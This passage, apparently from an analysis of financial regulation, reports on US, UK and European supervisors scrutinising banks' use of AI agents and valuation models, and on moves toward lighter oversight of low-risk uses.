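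In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes of Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026) that three American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. They also reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The FSB published its final practices two days later, on 15 October, and said it would update them as the technology changed.

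American policy is moving towards lighter rules for AI that looks safe. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July for lighter oversight of low-risk uses, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). A valuation tool can look low-risk at each bank that uses it when the banks are assessed separately, as with the $500 million portfolios above. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators also planned to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI, which their April guidance left out. They could use that request to ask banks which engines set their collateral marks and which foundation models those engines run on.
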